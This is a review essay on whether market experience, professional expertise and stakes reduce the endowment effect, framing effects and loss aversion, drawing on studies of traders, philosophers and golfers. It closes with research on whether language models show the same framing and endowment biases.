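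Experience seems to reduce the endowment effect even for goods that people don't plan to resell. This makes it less likely that dealers never had the bias and just treat whatever they receive as stock. In *Substitutability, Experience, and the Value Disparity*, List (2002) elicited buying and selling prices for Ripken ticket stubs, and gave some buyers extra money so that they were as well off as the sellers. Experience sharply narrowed the gap between selling and buying prices under two auction rules. More than 90% of participants said afterwards that they planned to keep the stub for their own collections, and leaving out the rest did not change the pattern. People may not have kept to these plans, but the results for mugs and chocolate also suggest that resale is not the explanation, because card dealers have no obvious customers for chocolate bars.

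In a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people measure gains and losses against what they expected to end up with, which may differ from what they currently hold. A dealer who expects to part with everything on her table would therefore feel no loss when she does. Fehr and Kübler tested the theory by telling half of their respondents about the swap as soon as they received the item, and the other half only at the end.

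Take someone who has the towel and expects to keep it. If she keeps it, she gets its value, $u(T)$, with no gain or loss. If she swaps, she gets the value of the notebook, $u(N)$, and also feels a gain of one notebook and a loss of one towel. Let $\eta$ be how much such feelings count compared with the value of the goods themselves, and $\lambda$ how many times more heavily a loss weighs than a gain. She swaps only if

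$$u(N) + \eta\,[\,u(N) - \lambda\,u(T)\,] \ge u(T), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad u(N) \ge \frac{1+\eta\lambda}{1+\eta}\,u(T)$$

With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, she will swap only if the notebook is worth at least one and a half times as much to her as the towel. If she knows from the start that she can swap, she can plan to go home with a notebook, and giving up the towel is then no loss. She should then swap whenever she prefers the notebook, so advance notice should push the swap rate towards 50%.

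The notice had practically no effect. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, had reached a similar result in the laboratory, where they varied only how likely people were to end up with a mug or a pen. Expecting to own an item did not by itself make people favour it as owners do. However, a dealer's expectations come from years of habit, and one sentence from an interviewer may not reproduce them. Fehr and Kübler think people may come to expect to keep an item the moment they receive it, whatever the interviewer says next.

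Their data also raise doubts about whether loss aversion explains the endowment effect, as is usually assumed. They asked respondents whether they would accept hypothetical bets, such as an even chance of winning €45 or losing €25, and people who tended to refuse were no less likely to swap. Other researchers have found mixed results, and some suspect that aversion to losing money in a gamble is a different trait from aversion to giving up an object. If so, a trader could lose her attachment to objects and still be just as averse to losing money.

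### Forcing people to trade

Engelmann and Hollard proposed that experience removes the fear of trading. They distinguish choice uncertainty, which is doubt about which of two things one would rather have, from trade uncertainty, which is doubt about the exchange itself. For example, someone might worry that the other person is offering a bad deal or that it would be rude to hand back a gift. Sportscard dealers could plausibly be confident about trading mugs and chocolate too, even though their knowledge of cards is useless there.

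This account also suggests why people learn slowly from trading. Someone who overestimates the risks of trading can correct her estimate only by making the trades that worry her, which she avoids. She will still trade when the gain is large, but then she may pay no attention to the risk and learn nothing about it.

*A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2009) tested whether trading experience removes the effect in 74 students in Martinique. In each of three rounds, the students received one of two goods, such as coffee or rice, and had five minutes to trade with one another. In half of the sessions, trading was optional. In the other half, students had to give back any good of the type they had started with, so those who didn't trade kept nothing from that round. Afterwards, each student received a rewritable DVD or a packet of paper as a reward for filling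 in a survey. The student could then swap it for the other item, alone with the experimenter.

After free trade, the average swap rate was 32%, a clear endowment effect. After forced trade, it was 46%, and the item students had received no longer had a detectable effect on which one they took home. Both groups had handled the same goods for the same length of time, so they should have been about equally uncertain about their choices. Voluntary practice seemed to make little difference. Three of the ten students who had traded two or three times in the free sessions swapped at the end, as did three of the ten who had never traded.

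With so few students, the difference between free and forced trade narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.054). The students had also interacted with one another, so their choices were not fully independent. The published version, *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2010), keeps the argument that trade uncertainty matters more than choice uncertainty.

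Forced trade could also have taught students that this experimenter likes people to trade. Engelmann and Hollard reply that a wish to please the experimenter is unrelated to how much anyone values a DVD, so it would count as another worry about the exchange rather than the goods. Their reply is fair, but it applies equally to ordinary swap tests, where people may keep what they have out of politeness. It also leaves open whether the students became less afraid of trading in general or only in that experiment.

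Engelmann and Hollard suggest that, in the terms of Plott's hypothesis, traders discover how they feel about trading rather than about the goods. A shortage of money may also push people into trades they would otherwise avoid. In Germany, respondents with lower incomes swapped more often, and people swapped more before payday than after it. Fehr and Kübler cite a study of small farmers in rural Zambia, who also swapped more when money was tight. The towel and the notebook cost the same for everyone, but €5 matters more at the end of the month, so real stakes may weaken this bias without any practice. Even a month's income did not help students in Nairobi with base rates, but swapping, unlike that task, requires no method that a motivated person might lack.

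### Is the effect a misunderstanding of the experiment?

If worries about the procedure matter so much, a better procedure might remove the endowment effect without any market experience. Plott and Zeiler (2005) argued in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* that the gap between selling and buying prices comes from people's misconceptions about the experiment rather than a special attachment to what they own.

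Most such experiments elicit prices with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. An owner states the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the draw is at least as high as her stated price, she sells at the price drawn. Otherwise she keeps the item. Suppose a mug is worth $4 to her and she asks for $6. If the draw is $5, she keeps a mug worth $4 to her when she could have had $5. If the draw is $7, she gets $7, the same as if she had stated $4. She therefore does best to state her true value, because asking for more can lose her a good sale but never raises the price she receives. People who are used to bargaining may need practice to see this.

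Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately, including anonymity, detailed training and paid practice rounds, and the gap for mugs disappeared. Plott and Zeiler (2010) later defended the work in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, writing that the right procedures can turn the gap "on and off". Because they used the precautions together, it is hard to tell which ones mattered. Kahneman and colleagues had already shown that their students could trade cash tokens sensibly, so misunderstanding the form can't fully explain their mug result.

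The main challenge to Plott and Zeiler's explanation came from their own unpublished data. Their participants had also stated prices for lotteries, as practice for the mugs, and Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the gap between selling and buying prices persisted for the lotteries. When Isoni and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also found no gap for mugs and a clear gap for lotteries. The pricing mechanism is the same for both, so if people ask too much because they misunderstand it, training that removes the gap for mugs should also remove it for lotteries.

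In their published reply, *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2011) maintained that all the mug data reject the endowment explanation. They attributed the lottery gaps to unstable attitudes towards uncertainty, and noted that they had warned about the limits of their procedure. Engelmann and Hollard offer a related explanation, that practice can remove doubts about a trade but a lottery ticket stays uncertain however often someone trades it. This may well be true, but it means that training removes the gap only for some goods.

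Even the mug result is uncertain, because two replications of Plott and Zeiler's experiment had different outcomes. Isoni and colleagues got the same result, but Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, later did not.

Swap tests allow a separate check because they need no pricing mechanism. A 2007 study by Plott and Zeiler, which Engelmann and Hollard discuss, found that swap rates depend heavily on how the experimenter hands over the item, since people may see it as a gift or as a hint about which item is better. The large samples collected since then make it seem unlikely that the effect is only an artefact of experimental procedure. The German interviewers followed the procedures that Plott and Zeiler recommend, showing both items and letting a computer decide which one to hand over, and two-thirds of respondents still kept what they were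 given. In the Zambian study, such details made no difference.

### Do prices correct people's values or create them?

Repeated trading can shrink the gap between selling and buying prices without teaching people what a good is worth to them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden raised this possibility in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003) and called it shaping. People who are unsure how much they value a good may take the last market price as a cue and move their buying or selling prices towards it.

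The vinegar experiment described earlier used a simple rule of this kind, in which each bid moves a fraction $\theta$ of the way towards the last price. Suppose that owners, who ask $s$, and non-owners, who bid $b$, both follow the rule and see the same price. The price then cancels out when we subtract one from the other:

$$s_t - b_t = (1-\theta)\,(s_{t-1} - b_{t-1})$$

If people move 30% of the way to the market price each round, a $3 gap between their buying and selling prices falls to 72 cents after four rounds. It falls just as fast whether the market price is $2 or $6, so the gap's closing doesn't show whether the price reflects what the good is worth to anyone.

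Loomes and colleagues tested whether past prices influence bids by auctioning lotteries repeatedly. Everyone knew the prizes and the odds, so people could learn nothing about a ticket's payout from other people's bids. Bids still tended to move towards the previous price. Someone who was gradually discovering a settled preference would have no reason to follow the market.

This matters for anyone who wants to use experienced people's answers to correct those of novices, as List proposes to do with surveys that ask what people would pay to protect public goods such as clean rivers. In his price data, experience lowered selling prices by about $17 and raised buying prices by about $3, so he puts the true value of the good much nearer the novice's buying price:

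$$\text{true value} = \frac{17 \times \text{buying price} + 3 \times \text{selling price}}{20}$$

Under this formula, a novice who would pay $10 for a good and sell it for $30 truly values it at $13. The formula assumes that experienced traders have learned what the good is worth to them. If they have instead learned the market price of memorabilia, it estimates what a novice would say after spending time in that market. A river has no market price, so the correction might not apply to it at all.

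Market prices may help cause the gap. Some psychologists think that owners who value a mug below its shop price still ask for close to that price, because accepting less would feel like a bad deal. In their experiments, bringing people's own valuations closer to the market price reduced or removed the gap. But neither this account nor shaping explains the results of swap tests, in which nobody sees or states a price. The forced traders in Martinique, for example, became more willing to swap.

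Repeated trading also leaves some other biases in place. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that arbitrary numbers kept influencing people's valuations in repeated markets where everyone could see the prices others had set. List (2002) found that people who saw only one of two bundles valued ten good sportscards more highly than the same ten cards with three poor ones added. Professional dealers, who handled such cards every day, made the same mistake.

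## Are professionals less biased in their own field?

Professionals can avoid one bias in their own field and still show another. Sportscard dealers, for example, swap souvenirs readily but misprice bundles of cards. Doctors, philosophers, financial traders and golfers also showed a bias when researchers tested them on problems close to their daily work, and in one experiment the traders were more biased than students.

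Comparing professionals with students is a rough way to measure the effect of expertise. Professionals are also older, earn more and chose their field, and many of those who did badly at it have left. Any of these differences could raise or lower a bias. The result also depends on the task, since an abstract problem may not use a professional's skills, while a familiar one may let her repeat an answer she already knows. As with real and hypothetical stakes, researchers need to compare the size of the bias in each group, not just the average answers.

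### Doctors and philosophers

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read their chances of living, and others read their chances of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures described living.

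The wording influenced the physicians, even though a doctor can turn a 10% chance of dying into a 90% chance of living with one subtraction. They were answering as imaginary patients and no treatment followed, so the study doesn't show how doctors choose for the people they treat. Surgery also became more attractive when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. These changes alter the information, so their effects are not pure framing effects. For example, a doctor who reads the word "surgery" can add what she knows about operations.

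Philosophers provide a more detailed test, because they spend their careers judging imaginary cases and looking for inconsistencies. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The two groups were similar in age and education, which makes those factors less likely to explain any difference between them.

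Everyone first rated two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to kill one person to save five from a runaway railway car. In the Switch version, someone diverts the car onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other version, someone either pushes a hiker in front of the car (Push) or pulls a lever that drops a person into its path (Drop). On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People were also more likely to give Push and Switch the same rating when Push came first (45%) than when Switch came first (24%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that these order effects were weaker among philosophers.

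The participants then answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people dying. On the first problem they saw, the shares who chose the gamble were:

| | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 |

Philosophers gambled slightly less often under both wordings, but the wording affected them at least as much. A rough calculation from these shares suggests that the philosophers' framing effect could be between 3 percentage points smaller and 17 points larger than the other group's. The study therefore makes a large benefit from philosophical training unlikely.

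Reflection didn't help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told a random half of the participants to consider different ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Median time on the first disaster problem rose from 45 seconds to 77, but the framing effect was no smaller. This is surprising because the instruction almost told people how to avoid the bias.

Of the philosophers, 62% said they were already familiar with framing effects and loss aversion, and 13% claimed expertise in them. The self-described experts showed no less bias, although comparisons are less precise with these smaller groups. Professors who specialised in ethics seemed more affected by the order of the trolley cases than other philosophers, but this difference could be due to chance. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the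 main findings about philosophers.

The experts may have had a good reason to answer differently. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure option is better in the "saved" wording than in the "die" wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because experts presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact. People also answered the same second problem differently depending on the wording of the first problem, moving towards the choice that wording had encouraged. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other rational explanation might work.

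Philosophical training may even make people more likely to adjust a general principle to fit a judgment they have just made about a particular case. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that it is morally better to harm one person in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal way when this helps several others, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no detectable effect of this kind among the other academics. In their 2012 study, the order of the cases also shifted philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, but their larger 2015 study did not reproduce that shift.

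Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a 2014 study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts showed a larger framing effect on the disease problem than college students did. But they also cite Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which found no significant difference in the size of framing effects between types of participant. The analysts may therefore be an exception, but framing effects don't disappear among highly educated people.

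### Professional traders

Financial traders face gains and losses every day, and mistakes cost them money. Yet they could be especially prone to myopic loss aversion, a combination of loss aversion and a habit of judging investments over short periods. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler proposed this idea in 1995 to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds over the past century. Someone who checks her shares every day sees many small losses, even if the shares rise over the years. If losses weigh heavily on her, she will need a higher return to keep holding shares.

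Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, expected this bias to be much weaker among professionals. They compared 54 people who worked on the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures and options exchange, with 64 undergraduates. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units of money and chose how much to bet. They had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Half of each group bet one round at a time and saw each result. The other half chose a single bet amount for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

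To see why this should matter, let $\lambda$ again be how many times more heavily a loss weighs than a gain. A person who judges each round separately finds a one-unit bet attractive if

$$\frac{1}{3}(2.5)-\frac{2}{3}\lambda>0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \lambda<1.25$$

Over three rounds, she loses money overall only if she loses every time. The combined bet is attractive if

$$\frac{1}{27}(7.5)+\frac{6}{27}(4)+\frac{12}{27}(0.5)-\frac{8}{27}(3\lambda)>0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \lambda<1.56$$

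Someone with a $\lambda$ of 1.4 would therefore reject each bet on its own but accept all three together. The average bets, out of 100 units, were:

| | Result after every round | Result after three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45.6 | 74.3 | 28.7 |
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |

The traders were more sensitive to the timing of feedback than the students were. When participants bet their winnings in three more rounds, traders who saw every result bet 39% of their money, compared with 60% for traders who saw only the combined result. Students bet 41% and 49%, respectively. The difference between traders and students was no longer statistically significant in these rounds, so there is stronger evidence that traders have the bias than that they are more biased than students.

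Professional experience may not have caused the larger effect. Haigh and List paid the traders four times as much per unit to allow for their higher earnings, and higher stakes can make an inconsistency larger, as Gneezy and colleagues found with the Allais paradox. The "traders" also included clerks and exchange employees, although many had previously worked as traders or brokers. The group with less feedback also had less freedom to change its bets, so the experiment didn't test feedback alone.

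Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, avoided this last problem by studying professional currency traders who didn't know they were in an experiment. The traders had signed up to test a new trading platform. For two weeks they could use £1 million of simulated money to trade a fund linked to the US dollar, and they received £1 of credit on a related platform for every £500 of profit. Larson and colleagues randomly assigned them to price updates either every second or every four hours. Both groups could trade at any time.

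Over the last fifth of the experiment, traders with infrequent updates held 36.4% of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 27.4% for those with constant updates. The infrequent-update group also made about 50% more profit. The difference in investment appeared mainly in the last three days, presumably because the traders first had to learn how the fund behaved. More years in the market did not significantly reduce the effect.

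This result makes it harder to blame the Chicago findings on an artificial lottery, but it has its own weaknesses. Larson and colleagues designed the fund to rise on average, so anything that led people to hold more of it would tend to raise their profits. The fund's return in one period was so extreme that they advise caution about the results. They analysed only the 151 professionals who logged in and made at least one trade, and the frequency of updates could have influenced who traded. The two groups also saw different price charts and may have formed different beliefs about the fund's risk, which would affect their investments even without loss aversion. The experiment had no novices, so it can't show whether professionals are less biased than other people.

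### Professional golfers

Professional golf is one test, because players perform a highly practised skill for large sums of money. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a professional usually needs to finish it. A birdie is one stroke fewer than par. In most professional tournaments only the total number of strokes counts, so a putt for birdie is worth as much as a putt for par. But if a golfer treats par as a reference point, missing a par putt feels like a loss, while missing a birdie putt feels like only a missed gain.

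Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, turned this into a prediction about effort. Let $p(e)$ be the chance of holing a putt with effort $e$, and $c(e)$ the cost of that effort. A golfer increases his effort until the extra benefit equals the extra cost:

$$p'(e)=c'(e) \text{ for birdie}, \qquad \lambda\,p'(e)=c'(e) \text{ for par}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, he tries harder for par and should be more accurate.

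Pope and Schweitzer analyzed laser measurements of more than 2.5 million putts by 421 golfers on the PGA Tour, the main American professional circuit. From a given distance, golfers made birdie putts about 2 to 4 percentage points less often than par putts. To rule out differences in the ground, Pope and Schweitzer also matched 2,828 pairs of putts on the same hole in the same round, from positions within an inch of each other. Golfers made 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts in these pairs.

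However, a par putt is more often a golfer's second attempt on that green, after he has seen how the ball rolls there. Accounting for earlier putts reduced the gap by roughly a quarter. The gap fell to 0.6–0.8 points when Pope and Schweitzer considered only holes where the golfer had hit the ball onto the green from far away, and so had learned little about the green from that shot. It was still statistically significant, but the bias may be much smaller than the simplest comparison suggests.

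*Loss Aversion and Learning in Professional Golf Putting* (Lee, 2026) addressed the same problem with 104,281 putts from the Korean professional tour. Among first putts alone, golfers still made par putts more often than birdie putts from most distances, though the gap was smaller than among all putts. The size of the effect is hard to trust because the paper's figures conflict. It reports a success rate of 46% for all par putts from 10 feet, but 56% for first putts and 79% for second putts from the same distance.

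Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, studied two holes that US Open organisers had relabelled from par 5 to par 4 without fundamentally changing them. Under the new label, golfers scored an estimated up to 0.19 strokes lower on one hole and 0.22 lower on the other, according to the University of Denver's *The Daniels Effect*. This supports the idea that par itself influences how professionals play. But the tournaments took place in different years, so changes in equipment and conditions are harder to rule out than in the comparison of matched putts.

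Golfers may also compare their score with what they expected. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a golfer who expects a bogey on a hard hole should treat par as a gain, so the difference between par and birdie putts should shrink. Pope and Schweitzer found that it shrank from 2.9 to 2.3 points on hard holes. The theory also predicts a smaller difference on easy holes, but they did not find one. *Reference Points, Prospect Theory, and Momentum on the PGA Tour* finds evidence that professionals also respond to par for recent holes, for the round and for the tournament.

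The best golfers were no less biased than the others. Pope and Schweitzer found no relationship between a player's world ranking and his gap between birdie and par putts, and 94% of the players had a gap in the expected direction. But all of them were professionals, so the comparison doesn't show whether amateurs are more biased.

Large rewards haven't removed the bias either. Pope and Schweitzer estimate that making birdie putts as accurately as par putts would save a golfer more than one stroke per tournament. Taking one stroke less in every tournament would have earned the top 20 golfers of 2007 an average of $640,000 more each that year, if their rivals' scores had stayed the same. Golfers may not be able to earn all of this, because if concentration is limited, trying harder on birdie putts may leave less of it for par putts.

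### When does expertise help?

Expertise does not always remove biases, even where feedback is fast and clear, as it is in golf. A golfer sees the result of a putt within seconds, and Lee found that golfers were much more successful with second putts than with first putts from the same distance, evidently because they learn about the green. But when a golfer misses a birdie putt, he has no way of seeing that he would have made it for par. One extra stroke is also hard to notice among the roughly 280 he takes in a tournament.

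Tiger Woods may not even have considered this tendency a mistake. After a round in 2007, he said he thought it was more important to make big par putts than birdie putts. Traders have similar difficulty noticing their mistake, because someone who watches prices constantly can't see how she would have invested if she had looked less often. Philosophers rarely get clear feedback on whether their moral judgments are right.

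Feedback seems more likely to reduce a bias when it exposes the particular error behind it, as List thinks each trade does for people who dread giving things up. This could explain why experience reduces the endowment effect among card traders but does not remove the framing effect among philosophers, though the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of feedback.

Expertise may also help when people can check an answer for themselves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2010 study in which philosophers did better than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where wrong answers are easy to check. But the philosophers may have been good at such problems before their training. General training in reasoning also doesn't always transfer to a new problem. In another study they cite, undergraduates who took a 40-hour lecture course in formal logic became no better at the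 Wason card task.

Similarity between the training and the test doesn't reliably predict whether the training transfers. Experience with trading cards carried over to mugs and chocolate bars, while many philosophers gave inconsistent answers to a problem they already knew. A habit of parting with things may transfer more easily than knowledge of a bias, because a trader can follow the habit without noticing that the bias might arise. A philosopher who knows about framing still has to think of the alternative wording and decide which of her two reactions to trust.

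A change of reference point sometimes reduces bias more than greater skill does. Among golfers who completed all four rounds of a tournament, the gap between par and birdie putts fell from 4.6 percentage points in the first round to 2.1 in the last. Their ability can hardly have improved that much in four days. Pope and Schweitzer suggest that golfers pay more attention to their rivals' scores late in a tournament, which weakens the influence of par.

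## Do language models show these biases when asked a single question?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including records of biased choices and reports of experiments on those biases. They could therefore show framing and endowment effects without ever having owned or lost anything. Stakes or practice can only shrink a bias that a model already has, so we first need to know how biased models are when they simply answer a question.

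### How the tests work

To measure a framing effect, researchers give the model both wordings of a problem many times, then subtract the share of answers that choose the sure option under the loss wording from the share under the gain wording. For the endowment effect, they ask the model for a selling price and a buying price for the same item. Each question starts a new conversation, so the model's answer to one version can't affect its answer to the other. People would remember the first version, so Tversky and Kahneman gave each wording to a separate group.

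A model's answers to the same prompt vary because it picks its words partly at random. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the model answers it, but not whether a slightly different prompt would give the same result. Thirty answers from one model are more like thirty answers from one person who doesn't remember the earlier ones than like answers from thirty people.

The first tests were small. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. The model rated a medicine 5 out of 7 in all 11 trials when told that 70 of 100 patients improved on it, and 4 in all 11 trials when told that 30 of 100 did not improve. People's average ratings were 5.2 and 4.6. Because the model's answers never varied within either wording, the 22 trials amount to one comparison.

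To test the effect of ownership, Suri and colleagues had the model play a coin collector who found a rare coin two years ago and an identical one today, and must give one to a museum. The model kept the older find in 37 of 40 trials, and 34 of 40 people made the same choice. But the collector owns both coins, so the test compares long ownership with short ownership. The model's most common reason was sentimental value, which a mug handed out minutes earlier in an endowment-effect experiment doesn't have.

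*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) was much larger, with 30,000 paired tests of 30 biases in 20 models. Its score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 6 and 4 give 0.33. Zero means no bias, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction to the human one. Framing averaged 0.41, among the highest of the 30. GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, scored 0.48 on framing and 0.62 on loss aversion, but only 0.06 on the endowment effect. Fehr and Kübler likewise found that loss aversion and the endowment effect didn't go together in German households.

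### Do models still show framing effects?

Many language models show these biases, and the effect can be larger than in people. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four problems, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, 600 units (or $600,000) are at risk, and the sure option keeps a third of them. Every problem appeared in both gain and loss wordings, 30 times each. The models had to answer with a single letter, and reasoning was turned off for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model with an optional reasoning step.

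In some runs, the models could first read up to four of seven "cards" with details such as cost, timing and the worst case.

| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
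| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, every gap exceeds the 22-point average that Kühberger reports for people, and four exceed the 50-point gap in Tversky and Kahneman's original study.

The cards seem to help most of the models, but part of the improvement may be an artefact. Most of the details count against the gamble, which favours the sure option under either wording. The models already chose that option nearly every time under the gain wording, so any push towards it could only narrow the gap. The prompts with cards also had a different format. GPT-4o-mini was an exception. Its gap shrank to 36 points with two cards, then grew to 66 with four.

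Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that they fall into two groups. Conversational models were sensitive to whether a choice was worded in terms of gains or losses, while reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, were not.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), by contrast, tested seven models with increasing reasoning budgets and found a framing effect opposite to the human one in all seven. The two findings can be compatible if a study counts only shifts in the human direction as bias. Such a study would find no bias in a model that takes the sure option 60% of the time under the gain wording and 75% under the loss wording, even though the model's choices depend on the wording. Studies need to report the direction of the gap so that readers can tell whether a model resists the framing effect or reverses it.

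Even a huge gap between a model's answers to the two wordings may reflect a very weak preference. In the disease problem, both options save 200 people on average, so a risk-neutral model has no reason to favour either one, and the wording can break the tie. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 showed framing effects when the problem was a story, but always called the options equivalent when it was purely mathematical. A swap test has the same weakness when people barely care which souvenir they take home. Researchers could measure how strongly the wording affects a model by improving the gamble's odds step by step until the model switches, then comparing the switching points under the two wordings.

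### Larger samples of models and of biases

Wang and Zhang (2026) ran the widest survey of models in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, testing 82 models from 11 families 20 times per prompt. The models had to vote for A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. One wording stresses that A keeps you alive, and the other that everyone survives if most people choose B. The share choosing B was 4.3% under the first wording and 68.8% under the second. The three Mistral models went from 0% to 100%, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%.

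The two wordings lead to the same outcomes except in an exact tie, and Wang and Zhang describe them as logically equivalent. But the best vote depends on what the other voters will do. If the other voters have read the same text, a wording that encourages people to choose B also makes B safer. A sensible voter might therefore change her answer when the wording changes, which she could not justify in the disease problem. The result shows that wording strongly influences nearly every family of models, but the 64-point shift is not comparable with a gain–loss gap.

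Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much smaller numbers in *CogBias*. In GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, adding a cue meant to trigger a bias moved answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These averages cover 30 biases, some of which push answers up and others down, so large effects can cancel out. The items also come from Malberg and colleagues' collection, so this is not independent evidence.

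Framing is one of the 30 biases in *CogBias*. On the framing items, the models gave the same answer to both versions only 17.7% of the time. Telling them to think carefully and consider only the objective facts raised this to 24.3%, but across all 30 biases, the same kind of instruction made the models slightly less consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had no more success when they asked philosophers to consider other ways of describing each case.

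### Selling for less than the buying price

The endowment effect, by contrast, was reversed in the models that Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sparks of Rationality*. They asked the models to price everyday items such as a plain white mug, a notebook and an umbrella. In the selling version, the model had "just been given" the item and stated the minimum price it would accept. In the buying version, it did not own the item and stated the maximum it would pay. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, asked $5.17 on average to sell and offered $7.89 to buy, whereas sellers in Kahneman and colleagues' experiments typically asked about twice what buyers offered. The other models, which included Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and a larger version of Qwen3, also offered more to buy than they asked to sell.

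The absence of loss aversion can't explain why the selling price was lower. Qwen3-4B gave losses about the same weight as gains when it accepted or refused bets, and by the usual theory that should make the two prices equal.

Tak and colleagues first suspected that the model treated selling as a sign that the owner wanted to get rid of the item, so they tried two more selling prompts. The average price was $3.84 when the owner wanted to get rid of the item and $4.13 when the item was an unexpected gift that someone else had asked to buy. The difference is in the direction they expected, but both prices are below the original $5.17, so a wish to get rid of the item can't fully explain the model's selling prices. They suggest that training models to be helpful may also teach them to ask for a fair price instead of a profitable one.

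A simpler possibility is that a model estimates the usual price of a mug, then goes below it when the prompt asks for a minimum and above it when the prompt asks for a maximum, whether or not it owns the mug. Kahneman and colleagues' comparison with "choosers" suggests testing this by having the model choose between a mug and various sums of money, both when it starts with a mug and when it doesn't. If it values the mug at about the same amount both times, the reversed gap comes from the words "minimum" and "maximum".

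The prices models put on things also change with the wording of the question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models would pay for particular features from their choices between options, and found a wide spread of values when the questions were paraphrased. The study covers only buying, so it can't show an endowment effect, but a gap of $2.72 between two prompts is weaker evidence of one if rewording either prompt could move the price by a similar amount.

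The three results on ownership don't agree. GPT-3.5 favoured the coin it had "owned" for longer, GPT-4o showed almost no endowment effect in management scenarios, and several open models showed the reverse effect. Both the models and the tests changed from one study to the next, so the differences are not evidence that the bias faded as models improved.

### What would expertise mean for a model?

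In people, expertise combines ability, training and experience in a field, but these can occur separately in a model. A model may be more capable in general, have extra training in a relevant skill, or only have instructions to answer as an expert would.

More capable models aren't reliably less biased. Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relationship between the overall amount of bias in their 20 models and either the models' size or their scores on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. The smallest, a one-billion-parameter model, had a framing score of only 0.10, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests, so its low score probably reflects difficulty with the task. Newer models aren't consistently better either. In Chandramouli and Gernand's test without cards, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 62 points, compared with 41 for the older GPT-4o.

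There is better evidence for specific training. Ge and colleagues compared pairs of open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the models that resist framing and those that don't. It is harder to tell whether the training itself helps or these models do better because they write out their working. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's test even with its reasoning turned off, which hints that training matters, though a result from one model isn't conclusive.

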